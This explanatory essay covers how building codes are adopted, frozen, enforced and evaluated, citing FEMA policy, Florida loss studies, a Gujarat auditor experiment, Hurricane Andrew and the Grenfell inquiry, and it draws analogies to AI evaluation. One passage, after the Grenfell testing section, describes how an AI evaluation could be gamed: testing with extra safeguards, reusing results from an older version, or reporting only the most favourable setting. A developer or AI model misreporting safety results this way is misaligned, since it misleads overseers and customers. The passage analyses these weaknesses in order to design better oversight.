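Some states use older codes for houses than for large buildings. Alabama and Michigan use the 2021 edition for large buildings and the 2015 edition for homes. NAHB expected the 2027 building code to appear in September 2026. If FEMA again drops the oldest edition it accepts, every state still on the 2021 codes will stop counting as current, even if its law hasn't changed. Some states are adopting newer editions. New Jersey adopted the 2024 editions in August 2026, effective February 2027, according to ICC NTA's *Off-Site/Modular Construction Code Updates* (2026).

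Congress may tie disaster aid to how recent a state's building code is. A bill to reform FEMA, which cleared a House committee by 57 votes to 3, would let the federal share of disaster costs vary between 65% and 85%. BuildStrong America's *Statement for the Record* (2026) explains that a state could earn a higher share in several ways, including by adopting and enforcing one of the two latest editions of a model code. The coalition, which includes insurers, builders and firefighters, supports the bill but does not want Congress to impose a uniform code. A state could still refuse to adopt a recent edition, but a private publisher's schedule for releasing new editions would affect how much federal money the state receives after a disaster.

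Adoption also varies widely between hazards and between neighbouring states. In early 2025, 74% of the jurisdictions exposed to hurricane winds had current provisions for them, compared with 29% for tornadoes. Louisiana has a mandatory statewide code based on the 2021 editions, and FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking* (2025), a fact sheet on five southern states, counts at least 98% of the state's tracked jurisdictions as current. New Mexico uses the same editions but exempts buildings with earthen walls from earthquake design in some seismic zones. Oklahoma uses the 2018 editions and requires storm shelters only in schools for more than 200 people, whereas the model code requires them in schools for 50 or more.

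FEMA counts no one in Oklahoma as living under current building codes, not even the residents of Moore, which adopted stricter wind rules in 2014. FEMA tracks which edition of the code a place uses and whether amendments weaken it, so a city that uses an old edition isn't counted as current even if it has added stricter rules.

### Freezing the code

In 2023 North Carolina's legislature passed House Bill 488, which stops the state's Building Code Council from updating key sections of the code until 2031. The council had spent two years considering updates, and the state's home builders' association pushed for the bill (Boraks, 2023, *North Carolina lawmakers override veto of bill that delays building code updates*). Some parts of the code dated from 2009. Governor Roy Cooper vetoed the bill in July, and the legislature overrode the veto in August. The law also gave authority over the rules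 for residential buildings to a new 13-member council from January 2026 (law firm Ward and Smith, *Decoding the Recent Changes to North Carolina Code and Zoning Regulations*) and limited the governor's power of appointment.

How much the law froze is less clear. In *General Assembly Overrides Governor Cooper's Veto on House Bill 488*, the environmental group NRDC described a freeze on the residential, energy, plumbing and mechanical codes, and warned that the state would probably lose access to a FEMA grant programme that had already awarded it $73.8 million. But the ICC's April 2026 chart lists North Carolina under the 2021 editions, so the law seems to have left room for some updates.

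California followed in June 2025 with AB 130, part of its budget legislation. The California Building Standards Commission's *AB 130 (Chapter 22, Statutes of 2025) and Impact on Process* (2025) describes a moratorium on state and local changes to residential standards from 1 October 2025 to 1 June 2031. The moratorium has exceptions for emergencies and wildfire protection, and local rules in effect by the end of September 2025 remain in force. The state's 2025 codes also went ahead, according to CALBO (2025), the association of California building officials. The ICC's chart lists California under the 2024 editions, so the state paused at a recent edition. But if the ICC keeps to its three-year cycle, it will publish the 2027 and 2030 editions before the pause ends.

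The sponsors of both measures were reasonably worried about housing prices. Nick Schultz, who co-wrote the original California bill, told the state assembly that homes there cost twice the national average and that a pause would give builders stability, according to Canary Media. Stability does help builders, because each code change can mean new drawings and retrained crews, and those who work in several cities have to track each city's amendments. In *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020), NAHB also argues that where disasters are rare, adopting the latest codes without significant amendments could raise the cost of a house and bring little of the benefit that FEMA advertises. The model codes already scale many wind and earthquake rules to the local risk, so this argument is weaker against rules on roof ties, though not against rules on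 insulation.

However, a freeze leaves every existing requirement in place, so it can prevent a price rise but can't bring prices down. It also delays changes builders want, such as a rule in the 2027 codes that allows the structural use of salvaged timber once a certified grader has evaluated it. The sponsors also wanted to speed up rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires. NAHB's *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms* (2025) cites a local news account that the authorities had issued fewer than 100 rebuilding permits on more than 1,200 applications. That looks more like a problem with processing permits than with new standards. Erickson's *Building Code Reform Needs Longer Cycles and More Scrutiny* (2026) proposes a more moderate reform, with cost analysis of changes and enough time between editions for cities to see how the last one worked.

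### New products between editions

The model building code has a clause on alternative materials, designs and methods that lets the building official approve something the code doesn't mention, so a builder doesn't have to wait for the next edition to use it. The substitute must meet the intent of the code and be at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in qualities such as strength, fire resistance, durability and safety. The applicant has to supply the evidence, and an official who refuses must give reasons in writing.

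Few building departments can test a new foam panel or adhesive themselves, so manufacturers pay private evaluation services to assess a product once for the whole country. The best known, ICC Evaluation Service, is a subsidiary of the ICC. If the code has no suitable test, the service first drafts acceptance criteria, which specify the tests and the required results. A committee of building officials votes on the criteria after a public hearing. An accredited laboratory then runs the tests, and the service's engineers review the data and publish a report on what the product may be used for and within what limits. Makers of metal roof ties commonly hold such reports, which list the load each model can carry.

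The report has no legal force. An official may accept it, ask for more evidence or refuse the product, and two cities can reach different answers. But an official without a laboratory has little basis for disagreeing, so the service, which the manufacturer pays, in effect makes much of the decision. The service has a reason to be careful, because its reports are worth buying only while officials trust them.

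Such a clause would be useful in AI evaluation, where a test can go out of date within months. A developer could propose a better test without waiting for a new edition, and specialists could assess it once on behalf of several governments. But somebody would have to decide whether the new test was at least as demanding as the old one. That would be harder than comparing roof ties, which can largely be done in pounds of force, because two biology tests with different tasks, tools and participants have no common unit.

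### Who owns the text once it is law

When a city adopts a code by citing it, the ordinance gives the code's title and year rather than its text, so a resident may have to go to the publisher to read the rules.

Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, paid $72 for a model code that the towns of Anna and Savoy had adopted, and posted it online as the towns' law. The code's publisher was the Southern Building Code Congress, one of the three associations of officials that formed the ICC. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), a federal appeals court sided with Veeck by nine votes to six. The majority held that once a town enacts a code, its text is that town's law and nobody can own it. The publisher kept its copyright in the model code as a model. The majority distinguished the case from those in which a law merely refers to an outside standard.

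That situation arose when the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a non-profit that writes technical standards, and two other publishers sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts such standards for anyone to read. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2023 that posting incorporated standards without a commercial purpose is *fair use*, a defence that permits some copying of protected work. ASTM kept its copyright but could not use it to stop this copying.

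Because UpCodes is a business, its case tested the limits of that ruling. Anyone with a free account can read the codes and standards on its site, and subscribers pay for tools such as annotation and AI features. In 2024 it began posting ASTM standards, including ten that the 2018 edition of the model building code cites. Philadelphia and other places had adopted that edition, so the standards had become law indirectly, through the code. ASTM sued and asked the court to make UpCodes take them down while the case went on. On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld a lower court's refusal to do so.

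The judges weighed the four factors that American courts use in fair-use cases, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises, and found that three favoured UpCodes. UpCodes was copying the standards to tell people what the law requires, the standards were factual works that had become part of the law, and a reader needs the whole text to comply. The fourth factor, harm to the publisher's market, was inconclusive. The ruling is preliminary, and better evidence of lost sales could change the outcome.

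Sales of standards help pay for writing them. The Congressional Research Service lists membership dues, publications and certification services as the usual income of American standards bodies. The Third Circuit judges had no figures for the share of ASTM's revenue that comes from standards incorporated into law. They accepted that a large loss might discourage ASTM from updating its standards, which would also harm the public. In the earlier case, the Washington court noted that ASTM's sales rose while Public.Resource.Org was posting its standards. That is evidence against a collapse in income, though sales might have risen faster without the free copies.

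Slow adoption both helps and hurts publishers. UpCodes posts only versions that a government has adopted, which are usually not the latest, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In*. ASTM has since updated nine of the ten disputed standards, and it can sell the new versions without competition from UpCodes until some government adopts them. But architects and builders have to follow the edition in force, which in most states is now several years old, and free copies of that edition compete with the publisher's own.

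A publisher that lost its income from book sales could charge higher dues or rely more on product evaluation, training and government grants. Book sales spread the cost over thousands of architects, builders and libraries, so the publisher doesn't depend much on any one of them. Dues and evaluation fees come more heavily from companies with a stake in the rules. A publisher of AI evaluation standards would depend on such companies from the start, because only a handful of frontier developers would need to buy the standards. If a government wants the text to be free and its writers to be independent of those developers, it will probably have to pay for much of the writing.

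## What inspection ratings, loss studies and a field experiment show about enforcement

A builder can leave out a roof tie even when the model code, the city's ordinance and the approved plans all require it. Christopher Miller, who works on the insurance industry's ratings of building departments, told a seminar covered by Claims Journal (2017) that many places had codes they did not enforce. For example, he said inspections had found required hurricane straps missing or badly fastened. Insurance claims give some idea of how much inspection helps. An experiment with factories in India provides the best evidence on whether it matters who pays the inspector.

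### How insurers grade building departments

The ratings come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a data company that belongs to Verisk. Insurers wanted them after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, because experts blamed much of the damage on lax enforcement. ISO developed its Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule with an insurers' research institute and the three officials' associations behind the ICC. It tried the schedule in 154 communities in four southern states, according to ISO's *What is the Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule (BCEGS®)?*

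To get a grade, a community needs a permanent building department, an adopted code, staff training, plan review and site inspections. ISO scores the community out of 100, with 54 points for administration, 23 for plan review and 23 for site inspection, and converts the score to a class from 1 (93 points or more) to 10 (fewer than 10 points). It grades houses and other buildings separately, and normally regrades each community every four or five years.

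ISO's *Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule (BCEGS®)*, a leaflet for insurers, lists 8 points for using a recent edition of the code and 4 for not weakening it, compared with 33.5 for training, certification and experience together. The grade therefore mostly describes enforcement, which it measures by counting staff, qualifications and procedures. None of the criteria in the leaflet involves re-inspecting a sample of houses to see what the inspectors missed. A rating scheme for AI auditors could have the same weakness if it counted certificates instead of re-running some of the auditors' tests.

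Around 2010, according to the leaflet, 18% of communities were in classes 1 to 3, 67% in classes 4 to 6 and 15% in classes 7 to 10. By 2017, Claims Journal reported, the shares were 21%, 58% and 21%, so both the best and the worst groups had grown. Verisk found that average grades improved in 31 states between 2005 and 2015 and worsened in eight. These figures are old, but in *Facts and Figures about BCEGS Grades around the Country*, ISO still presents its 2019 *National Building Code Assessment Report* as the latest national assessment. According to that report, only 12 departments had reached class 1 for commercial buildings and only four for houses.

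The grade can affect what homeowners pay for insurance. ISO files suggested discounts with state regulators, and insurers that use its filings can then apply them automatically. It had filed discounts in 45 states by 2019. The suggested discount depends on which band the city's class falls in (1 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 9, or 10), according to *ISO-Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule*, a page from MTAS, Tennessee's advisory service for city governments. A city that hires inspectors and improves from class 7 to class 4 therefore earns its residents no larger discount. A house also keeps the grade from the year it was built, so it doesn't benefit from a later improvement unless a major renovation earns it a new certificate of occupancy.

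Florida applies more pressure than other states. It requires insurers to use the discounts and adds a 1% surcharge to premiums in communities that refuse grading. A programme the state approved in 2003 gave a 15% credit to homes built after 1 January 2002 in class 1 to 3 communities, according to Insurance Journal (2003).

Elsewhere, officials may see no sign that anyone uses the grade. *ISO/BCEGS jurisdictional Survey* (Mozingo, 2023) asked local building departments whether they had heard of an insurer using their score. One official replied that they had never been able to identify "any real benefit to our citizens", except perhaps a discount on flood insurance. This is only one official's view, and ISO points out that good grades also help communities qualify for federal disaster-prevention grants. But a city council is unlikely to pay for more inspectors to improve a grade if nobody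 can show it the savings. Residents can't easily argue for a better grade either, because ISO treats the details of each community's grade as proprietary.

### Inspectors' workload, training and pay

A department gets full marks for inspection staffing if it has enough inspectors that each does no more than ten inspections a day. For plan reviewers, the limit is one commercial or two residential plans a day. Ten inspections in an eight-hour day leave 48 minutes for each, including the drive and the paperwork. This can only be a rule of thumb, since a water heater takes much less time to check than the frame of a large house.

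ISO's 2019 report also has data on what departments spend. The table shows its figures for the first six states in the alphabet.

| State | People served per department | Yearly spending per resident | Of which training | Average score for houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 34,355 | $15.18 | $0.16 | 49 |
| Alaska | 29,635 | $30.77 | $1.60 | 58 |
| Arizona | 98,303 | $21.10 | $0.21 | 58 |
| Arkansas | 19,696 | $11.39 | $0.24 | 44 |
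| California | 119,673 | $45.90 | $0.22 | 81 |
| Colorado | 45,690 | $38.10 | $0.64 | 59 |
| National average | 31,618 | $22.62 | $0.44 | not given |

A department with average population and average spending would have about $715,000 a year, including roughly $14,000 to train everyone who reviews plans or visits sites. Among these six states, the two that spend least have the lowest scores and the one that spends most has the highest, but spending and scores are only loosely related. Colorado spends more than three times as much per resident as Arkansas and scores only 15 points higher. These averages count every community equally, so a village affects them as much as a large city does.

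State law also matters. In 2017, Florida required inspectors to hold a certificate and renew it every two years with further training, while Texas required no certificate. In 2015 data, the average residential score was 72 in Florida and 54 in Texas.

Staffing building departments may get harder. ISO's report includes a forecast that the building industry will lose 80% of its skilled workforce over 15 years. This is weak evidence of a coming shortage, because the forecast counts departures but not recruitment and appears in a passage promoting the ICC's training programmes, in a chapter adapted partly from ICC material. It does suggest that many departments will depend on inspectors with little experience.

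### Whether stronger codes reduce losses

Florida is the best place in the United States to study this because it replaced its local codes with a strict statewide one after Hurricane Andrew, and seven hurricanes then struck in 2004 and 2005. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) uses insurance payments from 2001 to 2010 to compare houses built before and after the new code.

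Houses built to the new code suffered 53% less damage than older ones and were less likely to produce a claim. Their total losses were up to 72% lower. If the 72% figure reflects only these two effects, the new houses must have had about 40% fewer claims.

The researchers then estimated that the code saves $6 for every $1 it adds to construction costs, and pays for itself in about eight years. ISO reports a range of $2.67 to $7.93 from the same study, and Verisk reports $4 and a payback of 12 years from the same team's work. The ratio evidently depends on the assumptions, but all of these estimates are well above one. Czajkowski, Simmons and Done note in *Building for Disaster* that they counted only avoided property damage, and that including deaths, injuries and longer-term harm to a community would raise the ratio.

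The main difficulty with this kind of comparison is the age of the houses. Those built under the new code were at most about three years old when the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 hit, and a new roof withstands wind better than a worn one whatever the code requires. In a companion study, the same researchers found that the new houses also did better than those built in the previous decade, which were closer in age but still older.

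Hurricane Ian in 2022 provides a little evidence here, because some houses built under the statewide code were about 20 years old by then. A Florida Senate meeting packet summarises an analysis of more than 3,000 homes by the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety, the insurers' research group. None of the 455 homes built under the modern code had structural damage. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the older homes had structural damage, and homes without it can still have expensive water damage.

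National estimates rely on modelling. In *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), the National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit that Congress established, compared the 2018 model codes with building practice around 1990. It estimated that the newer requirements save $11 for every $1 they add to the cost of construction. The ratio was 12 to 1 for earthquakes, 10 to 1 for hurricane winds and 6 to 1 for river floods. Unlike the Florida researchers, the institute counted deaths, injuries and lost business, which partly explains its higher figure. The ICC, one of the study's sponsors, had an obvious interest in the result.

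FEMA modelled 18.1 million buildings, mostly homes, built between 2000 and 2016. About half of them followed recent model codes. The Congressional Research Service reports that FEMA expects that half to avoid about $1.6 billion of losses a year, or roughly $175 per building. This average is much smaller than the savings in Florida because it includes many places with little risk.

Models like these mostly estimate what happens if builders follow the code. The Florida claims come from real houses, some of which presumably had missing ties, so the 72% is the effect of the code as local departments enforced it.

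### Separating the code from its enforcement

Because Florida has one code for the whole state and almost never allows local amendments, differences between its cities should come mostly from enforcement. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation of a Statewide Building Code* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017) matched windstorm losses in each ZIP code with ISO's grades. The statewide code again accounted for a reduction in losses of about 72%, and better local implementation for a further 15% to 25%.

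Suppose a house built before the code would lose $10,000 in a storm. The code would reduce that loss to $2,800. If the further reduction applies to what is left, a well-graded department would bring it down to between $2,100 and $2,380. In this calculation, enforcement appears to save much less than the code does, $420 to $700 compared with $7,200.

The study compared better departments with worse ones, and nearly all of them inspected houses. Verisk reports that most Florida grades fell between 2 and 6, and that the scores for enforcement alone clustered between 3 and 5. The study therefore can't measure the loss from having no inspection at all, which could be much larger than 25%. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, researchers surveyed coastal building departments in southern states and found that about half were not enforcing the wind rules in their own codes, so those rules may have accomplished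 very little there.

Building codes and their enforcement vary more in Missouri, because each municipality chooses its own code and decides how to enforce it. *Convective Storm Vulnerability* (Czajkowski and Simmons, 2013) studied hail damage in the state from 2008 to 2010. It used claims data on more than 200,000 insurance customers, grouped by ZIP code and decade of construction, and 109,173 individual policy records from the insurer Travelers, of which 2,554 had a hail claim.

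The researchers sorted ZIP codes into those with an average grade of 4 or better, those with a worse grade and those with none, and controlled for hail size, number of storms, house construction and amount of insurance. In the grouped data, losses were about 20% lower in the well-graded ZIP codes than in the ungraded ones. The difference fell to 12% after allowing for fixed differences between broad areas of the state. In the Travelers records, the difference was 19% to 21%, or 17% with the same allowance. A 20% reduction in an average claim of $7,500 is $1,500.

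These results are less secure than their consistency suggests. Most ungraded ZIP codes are rural, and they may differ from cities in ways the data don't capture, such as the quality of local roofers. The researchers also averaged each area's grades from as far back as 1997, although a grade properly applies only to houses built in the year it covers. ISO and Travelers supported the research and supplied the data, and ISO sells the grades. Czajkowski and Simmons also acknowledge that a grade reflects both the strength of the code and its enforcement, and they leave the question of which matters more to later research.

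Model codes contain few rules aimed at hail, and builders don't have to consider it when they choose roofing materials. Czajkowski and Simmons conclude that lower hail losses are a side benefit of good enforcement. For example, an inspector who makes a roofer strip off the old shingles before laying new ones also makes the roof more resistant to hail. That is plausible, but a department's grade could also predict lower hail losses because careful cities tend to have careful builders and owners. If so, that care would also explain some of the apparent effect of enforcement on wind damage. Ruling this out would require assigning different kinds of enforcement at random.

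### The auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment with environmental auditors of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the state regulator, which could order the plant to install equipment or even to close.

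An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. A plant had little reason to pay for an accurate test when a cheaper firm would report an acceptable result.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the existing system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one for two years. The new system changed four things:

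- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- Staff from engineering colleges revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these repeat measurements.

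Among plants under the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new rules. They evidently knew how to measure pollution correctly, so incompetence can't explain the false reports.

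The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation among plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to lose from enforcement. The reduction matters as much as the improvement in reporting, because an honest audit achieves little if nobody acts on it. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator added random assignment of auditors to its rules.

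The experiment can't show which of the changes produced the results. Random assignment removed the auditor's fear of losing a client, the fixed fee removed the pressure to cut corners, and the repeat measurements made lying risky. The repeat measurements might have been enough by themselves, or they might have failed if plants still chose their auditors. A government that copied only the central payment couldn't know from this experiment whether it would work.

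Some parts would also be hard to transfer to buildings. An auditor can measure a factory chimney again a week later, but drywall may cover a roof tie within days, so a second inspector would have to arrive almost immediately or work from photographs. An emission reading is also a single number with a legal limit, whereas a building inspection involves many small judgments, and two honest inspectors might disagree about some of them.

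*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment that the same researchers ran in Gujarat over the same period. The experiment tested a simpler remedy, sending government inspectors more often. Plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for violating the standards, but their average pollution did not fall significantly. Inspectors had previously used their own judgment about where to go, and had already concentrated on the plants they suspected most. The additional visits found few extreme polluters, the only plants likely to face costly penalties. This is a reason for caution about the staffing part of ISO's grades, since a department can do more inspections without changing how anyone builds.

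### Public inspectors and inspectors the builder hires

A private inspector chosen by the builder may lose future work by failing a house, while a city inspector loses no income. City inspectors have other weaknesses, including heavy workloads, political pressure from large developers and sometimes bribes. A private firm may also arrive sooner and have specialists that a small town can't afford. The difference in incentives therefore doesn't settle which system catches more defects.

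American building departments already use some private inspection, with limits on who hires the inspector. For complicated work such as high-strength bolting and structural concrete, the model building code requires *special inspections* by an outside agency. The owner, not the contractor, must hire the agency, and the building official must approve it. Florida goes further and lets an owner hire a private firm to do the plan review and inspections that the city would otherwise do. The firm may not inspect a building that it designed or built, and the city may audit its work.

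These rules assume that an owner wants a sound building more than a contractor does. That is reasonable when the owner will live or work there. The rules offer less protection when the owner is a developer who plans to sell the houses within months. The developer wants the approvals quickly, and the buyers, who will bear the losses, have no part in choosing the inspector.

Nobody seems to have measured whether houses with private inspections do better or worse in storms than similar houses with public ones. The nearest large study, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013), analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State, where drivers choose who tests their car. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which gives them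 a motive for leniency.

The study was observational, and garages with many rivals may differ from others in ways that affect their results. It compared private testers with each other, not with public ones. Still, it fits what happened in Gujarat. When customers can easily go elsewhere, competition may reward the inspector who finds the fewest problems. A builder who puts up fifty houses a year has more influence over an inspector than a driver has over a garage.

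Florida could test this on buildings. Its departments know which houses had private inspections, and insurers know which houses later had claims. Simply comparing the two records would mislead if, for example, more experienced builders preferred private firms. A city could avoid that problem by sending its own inspectors unannounced to a random sample of both kinds of houses before the drywall goes up, and having them count the missing ties.

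## What inquiries into building failures found

Loss studies average over thousands of houses, while an inquiry traces one disaster through drawings, test reports and inspection records. An inquiry can therefore establish whether the fault lay in the text of the code, in what the government adopted or in the inspection. But inquiries cover only buildings that failed, which limits what even a long series of them can prove.

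### A strict code in Dade County

Hurricane Andrew hit southern Dade County, Florida, on 24 August 1992. Maher (1993) gives cost estimates of $20 billion to $30 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the county's building code was among the strictest in the country and required houses to withstand winds of 120 miles per hour.

Grand juries in the county investigate public bodies as well as crimes, and two of them examined the damage. According to the Miami Herald, they found that the county board overseeing the code had weakened it, served the interests of the construction industry and contributed to the destruction. They also found that homes in the south of the county were poorly built and badly inspected. Some of the destroyed houses were mostly particle board, and builders had not nailed down some of the roofs.

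Since 1961 the code had let builders fasten roof sheathing, the boards beneath the shingles, with staples instead of nails. No major hurricane tested the change for decades. A relaxation like this saves money on every new house immediately, while any harm stays hidden until a storm comes. A code board that deals with builders every month but sees a hurricane only once in a generation is likely to keep relaxing its rules.

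The building industry also gave almost a quarter of the money in county commission campaigns in 1980 and at least a third in 1986, according to Getter's *Do Builders' Bucks Buy Political Power?* (1992). These shares show how much the commissioners depended on an industry they regulated, but they don't prove that commissioners sold their votes, since 1986 was a boom year and builders had more to give.

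Inspection was too poor to make up for a weak code. The county had 60 inspectors and had been short of them for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoddy Housing Poses New Woes for Floridians*. Getter's newspaper, the Miami Herald, found 38 inspections logged in 64 minutes, or about 100 seconds each including any travel, and up to 82 in one day. The insurers' grading schedule allows ten a day.

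It is hard to divide the blame between the code and the inspectors, because a stapled roof would have passed an honest inspection. But the damage differed sharply between neighbourhoods that different developers had built under the same code, which suggests that workmanship and inspection mattered a good deal. Lennar, a large builder, argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *Home-Construction Industry in Florida Examined in Wake of Hurricane Andrew* (1992) that nobody had designed for a storm of that strength. The uneven damage counts against this defence, because if the wind alone had been to blame, houses in equally windy places should have fared about equally badly.

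Grand juries had warned the county. The Miami-Dade State Attorney's Office's *Grand Jury Reports* lists a 1975 report on the control of building inspections and a 1989 report titled "A Critique of Construction Regulation". The 1989 jury cited evidence that inspectors were not adequately policing contractors. But grand jury reports only make recommendations, and the rules did not change until after a hurricane.

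Florida's statewide code later took control of the code's text away from county boards. Miami-Dade's board now interprets the state's code, hears appeals and can discipline inspectors, according to the county's *Board of Rules and Appeals (BORA)*. The county also has a section of specialised roof inspectors and plan examiners, according to Professional Roofing's *One county's story*.

Broward County, next to the area Andrew damaged most, was slower to build up its enforcement. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, the Miami Herald found many improvements in new homes in 2002, ten years after the hurricane, but Broward had no way to enforce the new rule that homes withstand gusts of 140 miles per hour.

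An engineer who investigated the damage drew a different lesson. In *Hurricane Andrew* (2015), he recalls arguing that prescriptive codes rest on experience that is out of date as soon as it is acquired, and that their rules stop working when designs change. He wanted engineers to design every home in severe-hazard areas to withstand the expected loads. But performance standards also failed in England, which had long used them.

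### Grenfell Tower: the guidance and the tests

On 14 June 2017 a fire began in a fridge on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It spread quickly up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A refurbishment finished in 2016 had covered the tower in panels with a core of polyethylene, a highly flammable plastic. A public inquiry published its final report in September 2024.

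In England the government writes the rules itself. The law sets a performance standard, which requires a building's outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, given the building's height, use and position. A separate government document, Approved Document B, advises on how to meet that standard. For the surface of a tall building's walls, the guidance accepted a rating called Class 0, which was based on small-scale tests. A panel with aluminium faces could get that rating even though its core would burn fiercely once the metal failed. Another passage restricted combustible insulation and "filler material", but it didn't make clear whether a panel's core counted as filler.

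Designers and builders treated the guidance as if it were the law. The inquiry recommended that every section carry a warning that following the guidance will not necessarily satisfy the regulations. It also found that officials had known about the danger. In a large test for the government in 2001, panels of this type had burned violently, but the department kept the results confidential and did not tighten the guidance. Because the government wrote the guidance, the industry did not control the text, but it was still unclear and out of date.

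The second failure was in the tests. The inquiry found what the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* quotes as "systematic dishonesty" by the makers of the cladding and insulation. Each of three companies had its own method:

- Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large-scale fire test in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall. Its marketing then left the boards out.
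- Kingspan sold insulation for tall buildings on the strength of a 2005 test, although it had since changed the product.
- Arconic, which made the panels, held back results showing that they performed much worse when bent into box shapes, the form that Grenfell's builders used.

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran the Celotex and Kingspan tests. It was a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997, and manufacturers paid it for testing. The inquiry found that BRE staff were complicit in the Celotex test, and that BRE sometimes put its relations with customers ahead of the integrity of its work.

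All three tricks would work on an AI evaluation. A developer could test a model with extra safeguards that customers don't get, rely on results from an earlier version, or report only the setting in which the model looks safest. Selective reporting can mislead customers even without tampering. If a product has a one in four chance of passing a test, a company that runs the test four times has a 68% chance of getting at least one pass to show customers.

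The inquiry recommended that certificates include all the supporting test results, that manufacturers give the regulator a product's full testing history, and that the regulator issue the certificates itself. According to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), ministers accepted most of this in principle but refused to make the regulator a certifier, because that "would create a new conflict of interest". They propose to license private certifiers and supervise them more closely.

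Ministers have a point, because a regulator that has certified a product has a reason to defend the certificate when the product fails. But a private certifier still has an incentive to keep its customers, and supervision has to be good enough to outweigh that incentive. A separate public laboratory with no enforcement power would avoid both problems, though it would need funding. In September 2026 the government was still considering responses to its consultation.

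### Inspectors who competed for clients

The inspectors of Grenfell Tower's refurbishment were public employees of the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, which also owned the tower. The borough's building control department approved the refurbishment without properly examining the cladding and issued a completion certificate in 2016.

In England, the Building Act 1984 let private firms check building work in place of the local authority, so public inspectors had to compete for work. One private body started in 1986, and more joined after 1997 (Building Control Independent Panel, 2026). Builders could choose any of them or the council. The inquiry concluded that private inspectors had a commercial reason to keep clients happy, and that competition gave council departments the same reason. Many clients and contractors came to regard building control as a source of advice. Public inspectors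 can therefore face the same conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment found among private auditors, if their customers can go elsewhere.

The government set up the panel, under Judith Hackitt, in response to the inquiry. Its May 2026 report describes a further weakness in how England divides the work. Private firms can inspect, but only councils can issue stop notices or prosecute. A private inspector who finds a serious breach has to hand the whole project back to the council and lose the client. The panel heard that some firms put this off. Councils then receive difficult projects without warning, often lack the staff or legal support to act, and seldom take enforcement action.

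The panel also heard of extensions and standard house types that inspectors saw only at completion, when structural defects were already hidden. In 2012 and 2013, the government had removed several of the required notices to councils at key stages of the work, which left more of the inspection schedule open to negotiation.

The panel mainly recommends that builders no longer choose their regulator. A public body would instead assign an inspector to each project based on competence, capacity and risk. Private firms could still do much of the work, and builders could state a preference during a transition. The panel would also let private inspectors issue stop notices, so that they would no longer have to give up a job when they found a breach.

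This diagnosis rests on visits, written evidence and the experience of people in the trade. The panel did not compare defects in privately and publicly inspected buildings, so it can't say how much competition harms safety. Scotland never allowed private competition, and the Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) says the panel's concerns do not apply there. Comparing similar buildings on either side of the border might help settle the question, though the two countries also have different rules.

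The government has said it agrees with the panel's principles and will develop the policy further, according to Tresham, of the law firm Gowling WLG. Most builders in England can still choose who checks that their work meets building regulations.

### A new regulator and its queue

Developers cannot choose their own building inspector for the tallest residential buildings. The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator, which controls work on "higher-risk" buildings, mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Work on a new tower cannot begin until the regulator approves the design, a stage called gateway 2. At gateway 3, the regulator checks the finished building before anyone moves in.

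The law allows 12 weeks for a gateway 2 decision on a new building. In August 2025 the median approval took 43 weeks and the Building Safety Regulator approved only 39% of applications, according to Housing Today (2026). In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the median for new buildings was 20 weeks and 40 of 42 decisions were approvals, according to the regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) reports that 1,687 applications of all kinds were still live.

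The regulator's approval rate overstates how many applications succeed, because it leaves out those that never reach a decision. Between May and August 2026, the regulator made 340 decisions and approved 82% of them. Another 300 applications were invalid or withdrawn, according to FIS (2026), a trade body for interior fit-out firms. The regulator therefore approved about 44% of the 640 applications. Most of the 300 were for refurbishments inside existing buildings, where applicants may not have known what to submit.

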